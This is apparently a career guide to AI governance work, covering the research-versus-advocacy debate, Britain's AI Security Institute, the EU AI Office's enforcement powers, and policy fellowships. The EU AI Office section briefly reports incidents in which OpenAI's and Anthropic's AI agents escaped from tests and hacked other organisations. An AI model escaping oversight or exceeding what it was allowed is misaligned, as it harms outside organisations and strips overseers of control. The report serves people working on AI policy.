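Success is also hard to prove. CAIP wouldn't name the offices that had accepted its edits because that would have broken a serious norm in Washington. A group may have little to show its donors if it keeps quiet about its influence, but it may lose the trust that gave it that influence if it boasts. Green-Lowe suggested that researchers who think they are affecting policy should ask which officials they have spoken to that month and what those officials will now do differently. That is a better test than counting downloads, though an official may promise a change out of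 politeness or have already planned it.

### The dispute over research and advocacy

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts on the forum LessWrong in 2025, Green-Lowe argued that people worried about AI spend too much on research and too little on persuading anyone to use it. Using the websites and LinkedIn pages of groups working on AI governance in the United States, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He left out CAIP's own ten staff, who he expected would soon be looking for other jobs.

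He thought there should be more advocates than researchers. He used the analogy of a building site, where one surveyor can make a thousand carpenters more productive, but a site with one carpenter and five surveyors would build more houses if a surveyor learned carpentry. He also complained that most of the research was too abstract to address any particular law, so other people would have to turn it into a proposal before an advocate could use it.

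*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (Green-Lowe, 2025) argues that some policies are already clearly better than nothing, such as requiring a company to consult an auditor, an insurer or a regulator before releasing a billion-dollar model. Some people would rather wait until researchers know which policies work, but Green-Lowe didn't think more academic research would improve the chances of passing such a rule, and he thought delay could be fatal.

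His count is less informative than it looks because it sorts people mainly by job title. RAND's staff would mostly count as researchers even while they were sending drafts to the White House. Green-Lowe tried to allow for this by assuming that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as a full-time advocate, and the ratio was still almost three to one. But a few researchers with exceptional access may have more influence than dozens of advocates without it. The ratio also doesn't show whether funding another researcher or another advocate would do more good.

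Funders also fear that clumsy advocacy will politicise AI safety, whereas a useless research paper mostly wastes its author's time. A reader of Green-Lowe's post thought the subject had already become partisan, because advocates had taken their ideas to the Biden administration, which adopted some of them, and Republicans then opposed them. Green-Lowe agreed that pushing for an executive order that only one party supported had been careless. He also thought the order would have reduced the danger very little, since a company could report that its model seemed risky and release it anyway. Another commenter replied that having to report bad results gives a company a strong reason to avoid them.

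CAIP started in 2023 with money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and later received support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which backs work on existential risk. In under two years, with at most ten full-time employees, it held 406 meetings with congressional offices and wrote a model law that would have required audits of the most dangerous AI systems. In the spring of 2025, Green-Lowe appealed for donations, saying the group would have to close in 30 days without them, and it closed later that year.

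A former employee blamed the closure partly on funders and partly on CAIP itself, which had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lost two of its founding team early. The same person estimated that direct advocacy got about 2.5% of AI safety spending, or $20 million a year, but thought the share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. Funders seldom publish their reasons for rejecting a group, so outsiders can't tell how much they objected to CAIP in particular and how much to lobbying in general, which makes the closure weak evidence about whether advocacy works.

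Advocates have better evidence of their influence at the state level. The Secure AI Project, a small group that works on state legislation, co-sponsored California's SB 53 and worked closely with the legislators who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Both bills became law, though they might have passed without the group's help. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that was more demanding than SB 53 and that the governor vetoed.

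The dispute continued in 2026 with *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA. It repeats Green-Lowe's ratio and argues that governments and companies aren't even applying the safety measures that researchers already agree on. By its count, 40 members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). The author admits to a conflict of interest, since CeSIA does the kind of work the post argues donors should fund.

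The post also cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small shift. It concludes that one meeting with an official achieves almost nothing, so officials need to hear the same message several times from different people. That is a reason for donors to fund more than one group on the same subject, and a reason not to be too impressed by CAIP's 406 meetings. But the comparison with voters is imperfect, because an aide who is drafting a bill may change a clause after a single call.

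More advocacy helps only if the advocates ask for the right things. The CeSIA post acknowledges an objection from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, that acting early could lock in bad rules. It replies that this risk is small compared with the chance of an AI takeover, which its author considers high. Someone who thinks a takeover unlikely has much less reason to accept that reply.

Green-Lowe had complained that the main funders employed mostly academic researchers and needed people with political experience. At least one large funder has moved some way towards his position. In its October 2025 advertisement, Open Philanthropy asked for people with a strong record of changing federal policy. It said that it wanted to expand its US policy work substantially and that its main constraint was a shortage of staff. There is no evidence that his posts caused this. If experienced people are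 still that scarce, a former congressional aide who joins an advocacy group may be much harder to replace than a new graduate who joins a think tank. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports 3,700 applicants for one AI safety policy fellowship.

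## Governments outside the United States

People who aren't US citizens can't take most of the federal jobs described so far. One worry about working for another government is that the leading AI companies answer to American law. When the US Commerce Department sent its letter about Fable 5 in June, Anthropic switched the model off for customers everywhere, and no other government could have restored access.

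Other governments still have ways to change what these companies do. They can test models if the companies agree, set rules for anyone who wants to sell in their market, and negotiate common limits with other countries, including the United States. Britain has relied mainly on testing and the European Union on market rules, and both also negotiate.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to *Director AISI*, a job advertisement it published in June 2026, it has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. DSIT says AISI has tested over 30 of the most advanced models, many before release.

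Developers seem to use the results. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses AISI found, and none that CAISI found. But each company decides what to fix, and testers miss things, such as the jailbreak Amazon's researchers found in Fable.

AISI can hire technical experts because it is exempt from normal civil service pay limits and tops up technical salaries with a "technical talent allowance". The Civil Service Commission also let AISI use a faster process for specialist appointments, on condition that exceptions for senior posts become public (*Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*, 2026). Salaries for non-technical jobs are more ordinary. For example, the AI Security Institute's advertisement *Grants Manager* lists a salary of £54,415 to £64,995.

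The institute also has unusually good access to the prime minister. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both jobs for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The access continued after she left. In late November AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain about this. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It is hard to think of an American testing official whose written warning has so quickly affected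 what a head of government says, though the letter may not change what any company does.

### Comparing AISI with CAISI

AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. Transformer says it also has almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press puts the figure at about eight times.

Transformer and the Associated Press differ mainly in how they count CAISI's money. Transformer includes half of CAISI's two-year loan, for a total of $15 million, while the Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress. DSIT allocated £66 million to AISI for 2025–26, or about $89 million at $1.35 to the pound. That is just under six times the $15 million total and nearly nine times the $10 million, and the second ratio is close to the Associated Press figure. The lower ratio better reflects what CAISI can spend this year, while the higher one better reflects what Congress has been willing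 to pay.

Mint's *AI oversight* mentions £240 million in government funding for AISI in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million, so the larger sum presumably covers several years. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Unless Congress gives CAISI much more money, the funding gap between AISI and CAISI will probably grow.

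Neither institute can make a company hand over a model. CAISI has the advantage of working for the government that can restrict the companies' products, while AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies and the US government. In September 2026 reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. AISI confirmed that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

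Britain got at least some access back after several weeks of talks. On 12 October AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't give a full list. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as admitting that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". This matters to applicants because AISI could have excellent staff and plenty of money and still lose access to the most important models.

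A British law could give AISI firmer powers over companies that do business in Britain. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but Britain still has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Ministers' most concrete plan is to amend a broader bill on cyber security. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the amendments would deal with loss-of-control risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Their effect depends largely on which organisations they cover. A duty on hospitals and power companies to report AI incidents would be useful, but it wouldn't let AISI inspect a model before release.

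### The EU AI Office

In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had a law on frontier AI but no access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that had caused widespread concern. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model, which AISI had already tested. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access.

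On 2 August, the European Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many tasks). Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce large-scale risks. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these risks explicitly include loss of control.

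*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how the office's powers build on one another. The office can demand documents and other information. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider must give them access, including to source code. If the office finds a violation or a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

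The EU AI Office would rather not resort to fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice". A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Much of the influence of a job at the office may therefore come from knowing what to ask for in these talks, which companies enter knowing they could be fined.

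The office soon took its first formal steps. In late August it sent binding requests for information about safety, security and outside evaluations to developers of some of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office also wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations.

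As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation or fined anyone under these powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January.

The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the law applies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say it could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. An AI system could escape its developers' control long before anyone tries to sell it in Europe, and a law that applies only at the point of sale would then come too late. A lawyer who helped the office establish that the Act covers internal testing could do more to reduce existential risk than someone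 who spent years checking that companies had filed the right documents.

The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* warns that investigations could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. A company could also keep a model out of Europe to avoid the rules. It would lose a large market, but might accept that for a model useful mainly for its own research.

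### Getting a job in the AI Office

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had a combined 71 staff when enforcement began, and the Commission expects to add about 40 in 2027. The think tank Pour Demain recommends that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

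Permanent EU officials usually get their jobs through competitive exams. The Commission also hires temporary agents, often for highly specialised work, and contract agents, who add capacity where there aren't enough officials. All the new enforcement posts are for contract agents. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers an initial one-year contract that can be extended to a total of six years. The posts are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, and the listing includes loss of control among the possible areas of expertise for technical applicants.

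Applicants must be citizens of an EU country, know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory knowledge of a second. They can apply before taking a standard test, but must pass it before being recruited. The deadline for this call was 8 September 2026, and the office keeps the applications in a database that it searches when posts open. Being in the database does not guarantee a job, and the number of posts still depends on the EU budget.

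Pay is good by most standards but low for AI experts. The EPP Group's *Expert on Artificial Intelligence*, an advertisement for a job in the European Parliament, lists basic pay of €4,319 to €8,009 a month, plus allowances. The job is at the same contract grade as the AI Office's specialists and lawyers. EU staff pay little tax.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) attributes the office's staff shortage to pay, slow hiring and the small number of European experts. Hiring took several months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. There was also informal pressure to balance nationalities. A European Commission (2026) recruitment notice lists 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but says it reserves no posts for their citizens.

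People without Brussels experience can prepare through the Talos Fellowship, which combines training in European AI policy with time in Brussels and, for some fellows, a placement at an organisation that works on the subject. It can provide contacts and a first policy job, but fellows who want to join the AI Office must still meet the Commission's requirements.

### Diplomacy and smaller institutions

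Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027. It would commit them to keeping AI under human control, being open about risks and letting independent experts check developers' work. He has asked AISI to publish details of new international standards for discussion, so technical staff there may write part of a diplomatic text.

The biggest obstacle is the US government. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Without the United States, a compact could not bind the leading companies, but it could still give them a common standard, which they might adopt voluntarily or a later administration might accept.

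Cooperation on testing is less visible but has gone further. The United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is developing shared methods for evaluating models. Someone at a smaller institute may affect American practice by designing a test that CAISI or a company decides to use.

Canada and Japan both set up AI safety institutes in 2024. Canada's started with C$50 million over five years, a budget closer to that of the US CAISI than the UK's AISI. Singapore based its institute at Nanyang Technological University, so some of the work there is open to academic researchers. Singapore has good relations with the United States and China, and in 2025 it brought scientists from the two countries together to agree on priorities for safety research.

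International organisations mostly gather evidence and help governments agree on terms. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mainly rich countries, collects companies' reports on how they follow a voluntary G7 code for advanced AI. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting where governments discuss the subject. Only a few staff at either organisation work on frontier AI, and their influence depends on whether governments want what they produce. These jobs suit people who are good at drafting text that rival countries can accept, and who don't mind waiting years to find out whether it had any effect.

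China is different because it has its own frontier developers. Chinese officials can impose safety rules on DeepSeek and its competitors inside China, which US and EU officials can't do. But foreigners can't join the Chinese civil service, and the police supervise foreign nonprofits. For most foreigners, the realistic jobs are studying Chinese policy, translating it, or organising unofficial talks between Chinese and Western experts. Concordia AI in Beijing does some of this work.

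Chinese citizens have many more options, though they can't campaign against government policy as advocates in Washington do. Working in China can also limit career options elsewhere. Close contacts there may make it harder to get an American security clearance, while a past job in American national security may make Chinese experts reluctant to talk. Anyone who wants to do both kinds of work has reason to consider the order before starting.

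### AISI, the AI Office or a Washington think tank

Suppose a Polish machine-learning engineer has spent four years testing AI models and worries mainly about loss of control. She could apply for all three kinds of job, even though she has no right to live in the United States or Britain.

| | AISI | EU AI Office | Washington think tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she take the job? | Yes, AISI can sponsor a visa for technical staff | Yes, as an EU citizen who speaks two EU languages | Only with a US visa |
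| Power over developers | None, but often sees models before release | Can demand information and access, and fine them | None, but can advise officials who have power |
| Main risk | Companies or Washington withdraw access | Slow hiring, short contracts and timid enforcement | Losing the job may mean leaving the country |

She would probably learn the most at AISI, because she would work with more than a hundred technical colleagues and some of the newest models. She would have to check each advertisement for security requirements, because the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* says that vetting for some jobs usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. AISI can recruit from almost anywhere, so if she turned the job down, it would have a good chance of finding someone equally skilled.

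A European expert choosing between the EU's AI Office and a Washington think tank would be harder to replace at the AI Office, which can hire only from the small pool of European experts willing to live in Brussels. The office is also starting its first cases, and the way it handles them may set the pattern for later ones. At the think tank she would be closest to the decisions that matter most. But moving into federal jobs is one of the main ways think-tank researchers gain authority, and most of those jobs would be closed to her.

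For her, the AI Office looks like the best choice if the Commission goes ahead with its investigations. If the Commission drops them, or accepts that the research exemption covers what happens inside the companies, AISI becomes the better one. She should apply to both, because the AI Office may take months to answer. Taking a job at AISI first wouldn't rule out moving to the AI Office later. Friederike Grosse-Holz made that move, and at least two people went the other way in 2025.

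A Brazilian engineer with the same skills couldn't work for the AI Office, so AISI is the obvious choice. But AISI's non-technical staff, including policy analysts, have to meet civil service nationality rules. Commonwealth citizens meet them, so an Indian analyst with the right to work in Britain could apply. A Polish analyst without settled status in Britain generally couldn't, and would do better to look for work in Brussels. A Brazilian analyst would normally be ineligible for both AISI and the AI Office, and might find a research group or think tank willing to sponsor a visa more useful than any government.

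## Getting in: fellowships, degrees and formal requirements

People who know machine learning or law but have never worked in policy often find that offices want experience they can only get in a policy job. Fellowships are a common way to get that experience. Usually, a nonprofit selects and pays the fellows, who work in a government office or think tank for up to two years.

### How a fellowship works

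The Horizon Fellowship, for example, places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints the terms for 2027. Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. From January to March, fellows train remotely and part-time, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May, they apply to host offices, and Horizon provides introductions and interview practice. Horizon reports that nearly all fellows find a host and that most get several offers.

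Most Horizon fellows start work in the summer. Horizon pays their salaries, and the host supervises and directs their work. Horizon says in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* that the fellow and the host choose the subject. Critics still object to how much of Horizon's money comes from donors with strong views on AI risk. A fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and a second in Congress or an agency, or the other way round. When the funding ends, the fellow needs a job, with the host or elsewhere.

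The host gets a specialist without paying a salary, which is valuable to a congressional office with a small budget and nobody who understands AI. Many fellows' posts would not exist without donor funding, which also changes the problem of replaceability. But if a fellow drops out, the programme can offer the place to the next finalist, who may have much the same skills and worries about AI, so a fellow's counterfactual impact could be small even if the programme's is large.

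TechCongress works similarly but faster, and it places technologists only in Congress. Fellows spend three weeks learning about Congress and visiting technology policy experts, then three weeks finding an office. They don't always end up where they expected. Victoria Houed hoped to work on consumer protection but was placed with the Speaker of the House, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*. She helped write an antitrust report on digital markets and later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department.

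TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* warns that fellows rarely get a law passed during their year, and the programme judges them mainly by what they learn. TechCongress also says in a job advertisement that it avoids candidates with narrow interests or agendas. An applicant who wants to work only on AI takeover would probably do badly, and might not enjoy working in an office that also needs help with other issues, such as broadband.

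### Why a nonprofit can pay someone who works for the government

Executive branch officials generally commit a crime if they accept a salary for their government work from anyone except the government. The main legal way for a nonprofit to pay them is through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a federal agency borrow an employee from a university, a state government or certain nonprofits. Georgetown lent Ben Buchanan to the Biden White House, apparently under this law.

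The lending organization can keep paying some or all of the person's salary. Cusick (2006), then the government's chief ethics official, explained in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* why this doesn't break the ban on outside pay. Cusick relied on informal advice from Justice Department lawyers, who reasoned that the ban couldn't sensibly forbid the two sides from splitting the cost, because Congress had expressly allowed it.

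According to eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, a nonprofit qualifies only if one of its principal functions is to offer services such as research, advice or education to governments or universities concerned with public management. The agency has to certify this, and then the agency, the nonprofit and the employee sign a written agreement. The loan can last two years, with an extension of up to two more.

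The law is not well suited to people who want to change careers. The lender must already have employed the person in a career position for at least 90 days, so a nonprofit can't hire an engineer and immediately lend her to CAISI. In its guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the government's personnel office, OPM, rules out using the scheme to help people change careers and tells agencies not to offer borrowed staff permanent appointments. Someone who wants to stay would presumably have to apply for a job in the normal way.

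Borrowed staff also have to follow federal ethics rules. Without a waiver, they can't take part in a decision that would directly affect their home organisation's finances. For example, a think-tank researcher on loan couldn't help decide whether the agency should give the think tank a grant.

Congressional rules allow members to take on fellows paid by outside organisations. POGO, a watchdog group, says these fellowships are meant mainly to educate the fellow, and that the most important rule bars fellows from work related to their sponsor's interests. In the Senate, the fellow's supervisor must report who is paying and how much. POGO objected in *Congress Amend House Rules on Congressional Fellows* that the House had no such requirement.

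### The main programmes

Some fellowships are full-time jobs, while others are more like courses. Horizon's Career Accelerator is a nine-month remote programme for people still trying to enter the field. It offers a mentor, help with applications and introductions to hiring managers. La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) puts the time needed at up to five hours a week during the optional training and usually less than two otherwise. Participants can ask for up to $100,000 to cover costs such as an unpaid internship or a move to Washington.

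TechCongress has one fellowship for people with two to six years' experience and another for those with at least eight. The first pays a stipend of $6,500 a month, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. The second pays $96,750 for the year, according to *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. *Where They're Serving*, also from TechCongress, lists 15 fellows in the 2026 cohort, while Roll Call counted 16.

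The Foundation for American Innovation runs an eight-week course for conservatives who work in policy or want to. In the summer of 2026 it had 20 places and was called the *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*. The next round, renamed the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, takes two or three hours in a typical week, plus a weekend retreat. Government employees can join if their ethics office agrees. The speakers include the National Security Council's senior director for cyber, so the contacts may be more useful than the reading list.

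GovAI's fellows spend three months on a research project with a supervisor. Its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States. GovAI offers to sponsor temporary visas for its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* in London.

| Programme | Who can apply | Length | Pay | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | Junior: usually under 3 years' work. Fellow: 3 or more, or a PhD. Senior: 12 or more | 6 months for juniors, 12 for others, with a possible second term | Base salary of $78,000, $130,000 or at least $190,000 | More than 100 fellows and alumni in total |
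| Horizon Career Accelerator | Any level of experience, usually with US work authorisation | 9 months, part-time | Grants of up to $100,000 on request | Not stated |
| TechCongress | US citizens and some immigrants who arrived as children | About 10 or 12 months | $78,000 a year pro rata, or $96,750 | 15 in 2026 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Conservatives in or entering policy | 8 weeks, part-time | $1,500 | 20 in summer 2026 |
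| GovAI, Washington | Anyone with the right to work in the US | 3 months | $21,000 | Not stated |
| GovAI, London | Open to people who need a visa | 3 months | £12,000 | Not stated |

Pay differs widely even between programmes that lead to the same offices. TechCongress would pay an engineer with five years' experience $65,000 for ten months, while Horizon would pay $130,000 for a year, plus $17,000 towards benefits. But Horizon's junior fellows can work only at think tanks, so someone just out of university can't use the fellowship to go straight into government.

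TechCongress and GovAI don't give acceptance rates in their application guides. The large number of applicants for the Federation of American Scientists' AI safety fellowship suggests that fellowships can be very hard to get, so it makes sense to apply to several programmes and to ordinary jobs.

Several of these programmes test similar skills, so applicants can prepare for them together. TechCongress asks for a technology policy memo, and its reviewers don't see applicants' names in the first round. GovAI uses a 20-minute reasoning test followed by a paid work test. Being able to explain something technical to a busy person who doesn't know the field helps in both memos and interviews. In *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, Khan says that reviewers notice when a language model has written large parts of an essay, and that everyone else has access to the same models.

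### What the success rates measure

Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government jobs. TechCongress' founder told Roll Call that two-thirds of its graduates go into public service and nonprofits. These figures count different things, so they don't show that Horizon is more successful. TechCongress says the remaining third go back to industry, mostly in more policy-oriented roles. Counting those as policy jobs would bring its figure close to 100%.

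The number is much lower if it includes only fellows who became full-time congressional staff. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of its first 130 fellows, or 27%, had done so. Those hires are still useful to Congress, but an applicant can't count on the fellowship leading to a permanent job there.

None of these figures measures the effect of the fellowships, because the programmes choose talented people who want to work in policy, and many of them might have found policy jobs anyway. Suppose 90 out of 100 Horizon fellows get such jobs. The fellowship made the difference for 30 people if 60 would have got policy jobs without it, but for only five if 85 would have.

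The best test of a fellowship's effect would be to choose fellows at random from equally good finalists and follow both groups for years. The next best is to compare fellows with finalists who didn't take part. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* does this for four American programmes, using data from professional profiles and covering more than 2,000 applicants. It measures how much government employment changed in each group and treats the difference between the two changes as the fellowship's effect. This accounts for constant differences between the groups, such as fellows always having been keener on government work.

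In the year after the programmes ended, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap later shrank but remained eight years after the fellowships began. Finalists were just as likely to be employed, but more of them worked in universities, professional services or other private companies.

This is good evidence that a fellowship can change where people work. However, none of the four programmes was about AI, and the method can't rule out that selectors picked people who were about to commit to government anyway. The study also counts jobs but doesn't measure what people achieved in them. If Horizon had the same effect on policy jobs, about 60 of every 100 alumni would have got one without it. Horizon and TechCongress could estimate their own effects by tracking their finalists, who have already given them names, résumés and references.

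### Other ways in

New graduates can apply directly for jobs in congressional offices. They often start as interns or as staff assistants, who answer the phone and greet visitors, and then become legislative correspondents, who draft replies to constituents. After that they may get a few policy subjects of their own. Members often prefer applicants from their own state or district, so the offices of an applicant's own representative and senators are a good place to start. The work is dull at first and the pay is low, but applicants don't have to wait for a yearly fellowship deadline, and they can learn how an office makes decisions.

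A policy master's degree usually takes two years and is most useful to people with little relevant experience and few contacts. TechCongress counts two years of graduate study the same as two years of work, so an engineer doesn't need a master's to qualify. Horizon accepts a PhD in place of three years' experience, which could move a new graduate from its junior level to the one that pays $130,000. NIST gave no credit for degrees when it advertised technical jobs at CAISI.

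Scholarships can change whether a degree is worth taking. Harvard Kennedy School's *American Service Fellowship FAQs* describes 50 places on a mid-career master's in public administration, with full tuition and a stipend, for people already in public service. A law degree takes three years and is most useful for jobs that involve drafting or enforcing rules, and some of those jobs require one. Any long degree also takes time away from policy work, which is a drawback for people who expect dangerous AI soon.

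Technical experience can get people into government faster and at higher pay. In July 2026, Horizon was recruiting for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to put experienced people in executive branch offices as soon as possible. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists pay of $170,000 to more than $200,000 for people with roughly two to six years of relevant experience, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. Technical skill alone may not be enough, because Horizon also wanted people who could write a clear memo and be useful from their first day.

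Public writing lets strangers judge someone's work before they meet. Horizon accepts policy writing and serious self-study as evidence of expertise. Narrow subjects tend to be the most useful. An aide might reply to someone who has found a gap in her bill's definition of a safety incident, but has little reason to read another essay on why AI is dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists offers a part-time fellowship with a $5,000 stipend for people who want to put a policy memo into practice, and may give an extra $1,000 to the person with the most specific and actionable plan.

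Contacts matter partly because some jobs are never advertised. Horizon passes these openings to people in the Career Accelerator. It also runs a workshop in Washington with the Foundation for American Innovation, and the first application form takes about 15 minutes. Harvard University's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) notes that many past participants went on to the two organisations' longer programmes. They may have been strong candidates already, but the workshop is a low-commitment way to find out whether the work appeals.

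### Citizenship, clearances and slow hiring

Citizenship is the hardest barrier to get around, even for fellowships. The Rapid Response Fellowship and TechCongress both require it, with an exception at TechCongress only for immigrants eligible for a programme that protects some people who arrived as children. Other non-citizens can work in Congress through the American Political Science Association (APSA) fellowship if they already have a suitable visa, which APSA can't help them get. APSA's *Prospective Fellow Resources* lists a stipend of $66,000 for nine and a half months in 2025–26.

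Many policy jobs don't need a security clearance. TechCongress doesn't require one, although committees that handle classified material may be reluctant to take its fellows. For jobs that do, Harvard Law School's *Security Clearances* warns that dual citizenship, a foreign spouse or a lot of travel abroad can delay approval. Dual citizenship with some countries, such as Iran, can make approval almost impossible. People with these complications can still apply, but they shouldn't resign from their current job until they have the clearance.

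Past drug use doesn't automatically rule an applicant out, though use within the past year may cause difficulties, according to the CIA's *Ask Molly Illegal Drug Use Update*. Current use does rule people out, including marijuana use in states where it's legal. In *Director of National Intelligence Gives Clarification on Marijuana Issues and Clearance Holders*, Kyzer (2022) advises applicants to stop no later than when they apply.

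For federal jobs more generally, Kaplan-Moss quotes a 2021 memo that bars agencies from automatically rejecting people for past marijuana use. Lying about past use can disqualify an applicant even when the use itself wouldn't. This guidance is several years old, so applicants should check the current rules with the agency.

Some fellowships help pay for a move to Washington. Horizon pays up to $3,000. TechCongress, which doesn't allow remote work, pays up to $2,000 for the move and up to $2,000 more for the first month's accommodation.

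Federal hiring can be slow. Even borrowing someone from a nonprofit takes three to six months on average once the paperwork begins, and sometimes a year, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*. The main shortcut is direct-hire authority, which is meant for severe shortages and critical needs and which NIST has used for CAISI. It removes one slow step, but a background check can still take months.

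### Three people looking for a first job

Suppose a machine-learning engineer with US citizenship decides in December 2026 to leave her company after five years. She has missed the deadlines for the 2027 Horizon and TechCongress fellowships. TechCongress will next take applications in the summer of 2027, for fellowships starting in January 2028. If Horizon keeps its present calendar, she could apply by August 2027 and start in the summer of 2028.

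CAISI could be a much quicker route, because she has the year of machine-learning or software work that NIST asked for. She should apply as soon as it advertises a suitable post and look for jobs with the new congressional committees at the same time. If she uses marijuana, she should stop now, even if it's legal where she lives. In the meantime, she could write a two-page memo on a question she knows well, such as what a company can and can't learn by testing a model before release.

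If CAISI offers her a job, it is probably her best first one, provided she can accept a fixed-term appointment and uncertainty about who will run the centre. If she would rather write laws, she could wait for TechCongress. One of its 2026 fellows, Alexander Koch, works on chips and export controls for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. As a fellow, she would have to live on $6,500 a month and start looking for another job before the year was over.

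The second person has just finished an economics degree in Nairobi. She is a Kenyan citizen with no right to work in the United States or Britain, which excludes her from TechCongress and GovAI's Washington fellowship. Horizon's Career Accelerator considers exceptional foreign applicants only for routes that don't need sponsorship, such as graduate school or remote research.

GovAI's London fellowship is a better choice, because it has no degree requirement and can sponsor a three-month visa. The winter deadline has passed, but GovAI also took fellows in summer 2026, so she should watch for a summer 2027 round. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is an alternative for people who don't want to do traditional research. Its summer 2026 projects included some from AISI. She would need to ask whether it offers the same visa help.

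Three months is short, so she should contact possible employers in the first few weeks. A realistic first job would be as a research assistant at a British think tank that will sponsor a longer visa. As a Commonwealth citizen, she would meet the nationality rules for AISI's policy jobs once she had the right to work. If GovAI turned her down, she could try the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whose three-month fellowship allowed remote work and paid $15,000 in 2026, according to Rutgers University. She would have to check whether the institute could pay someone in Kenya.

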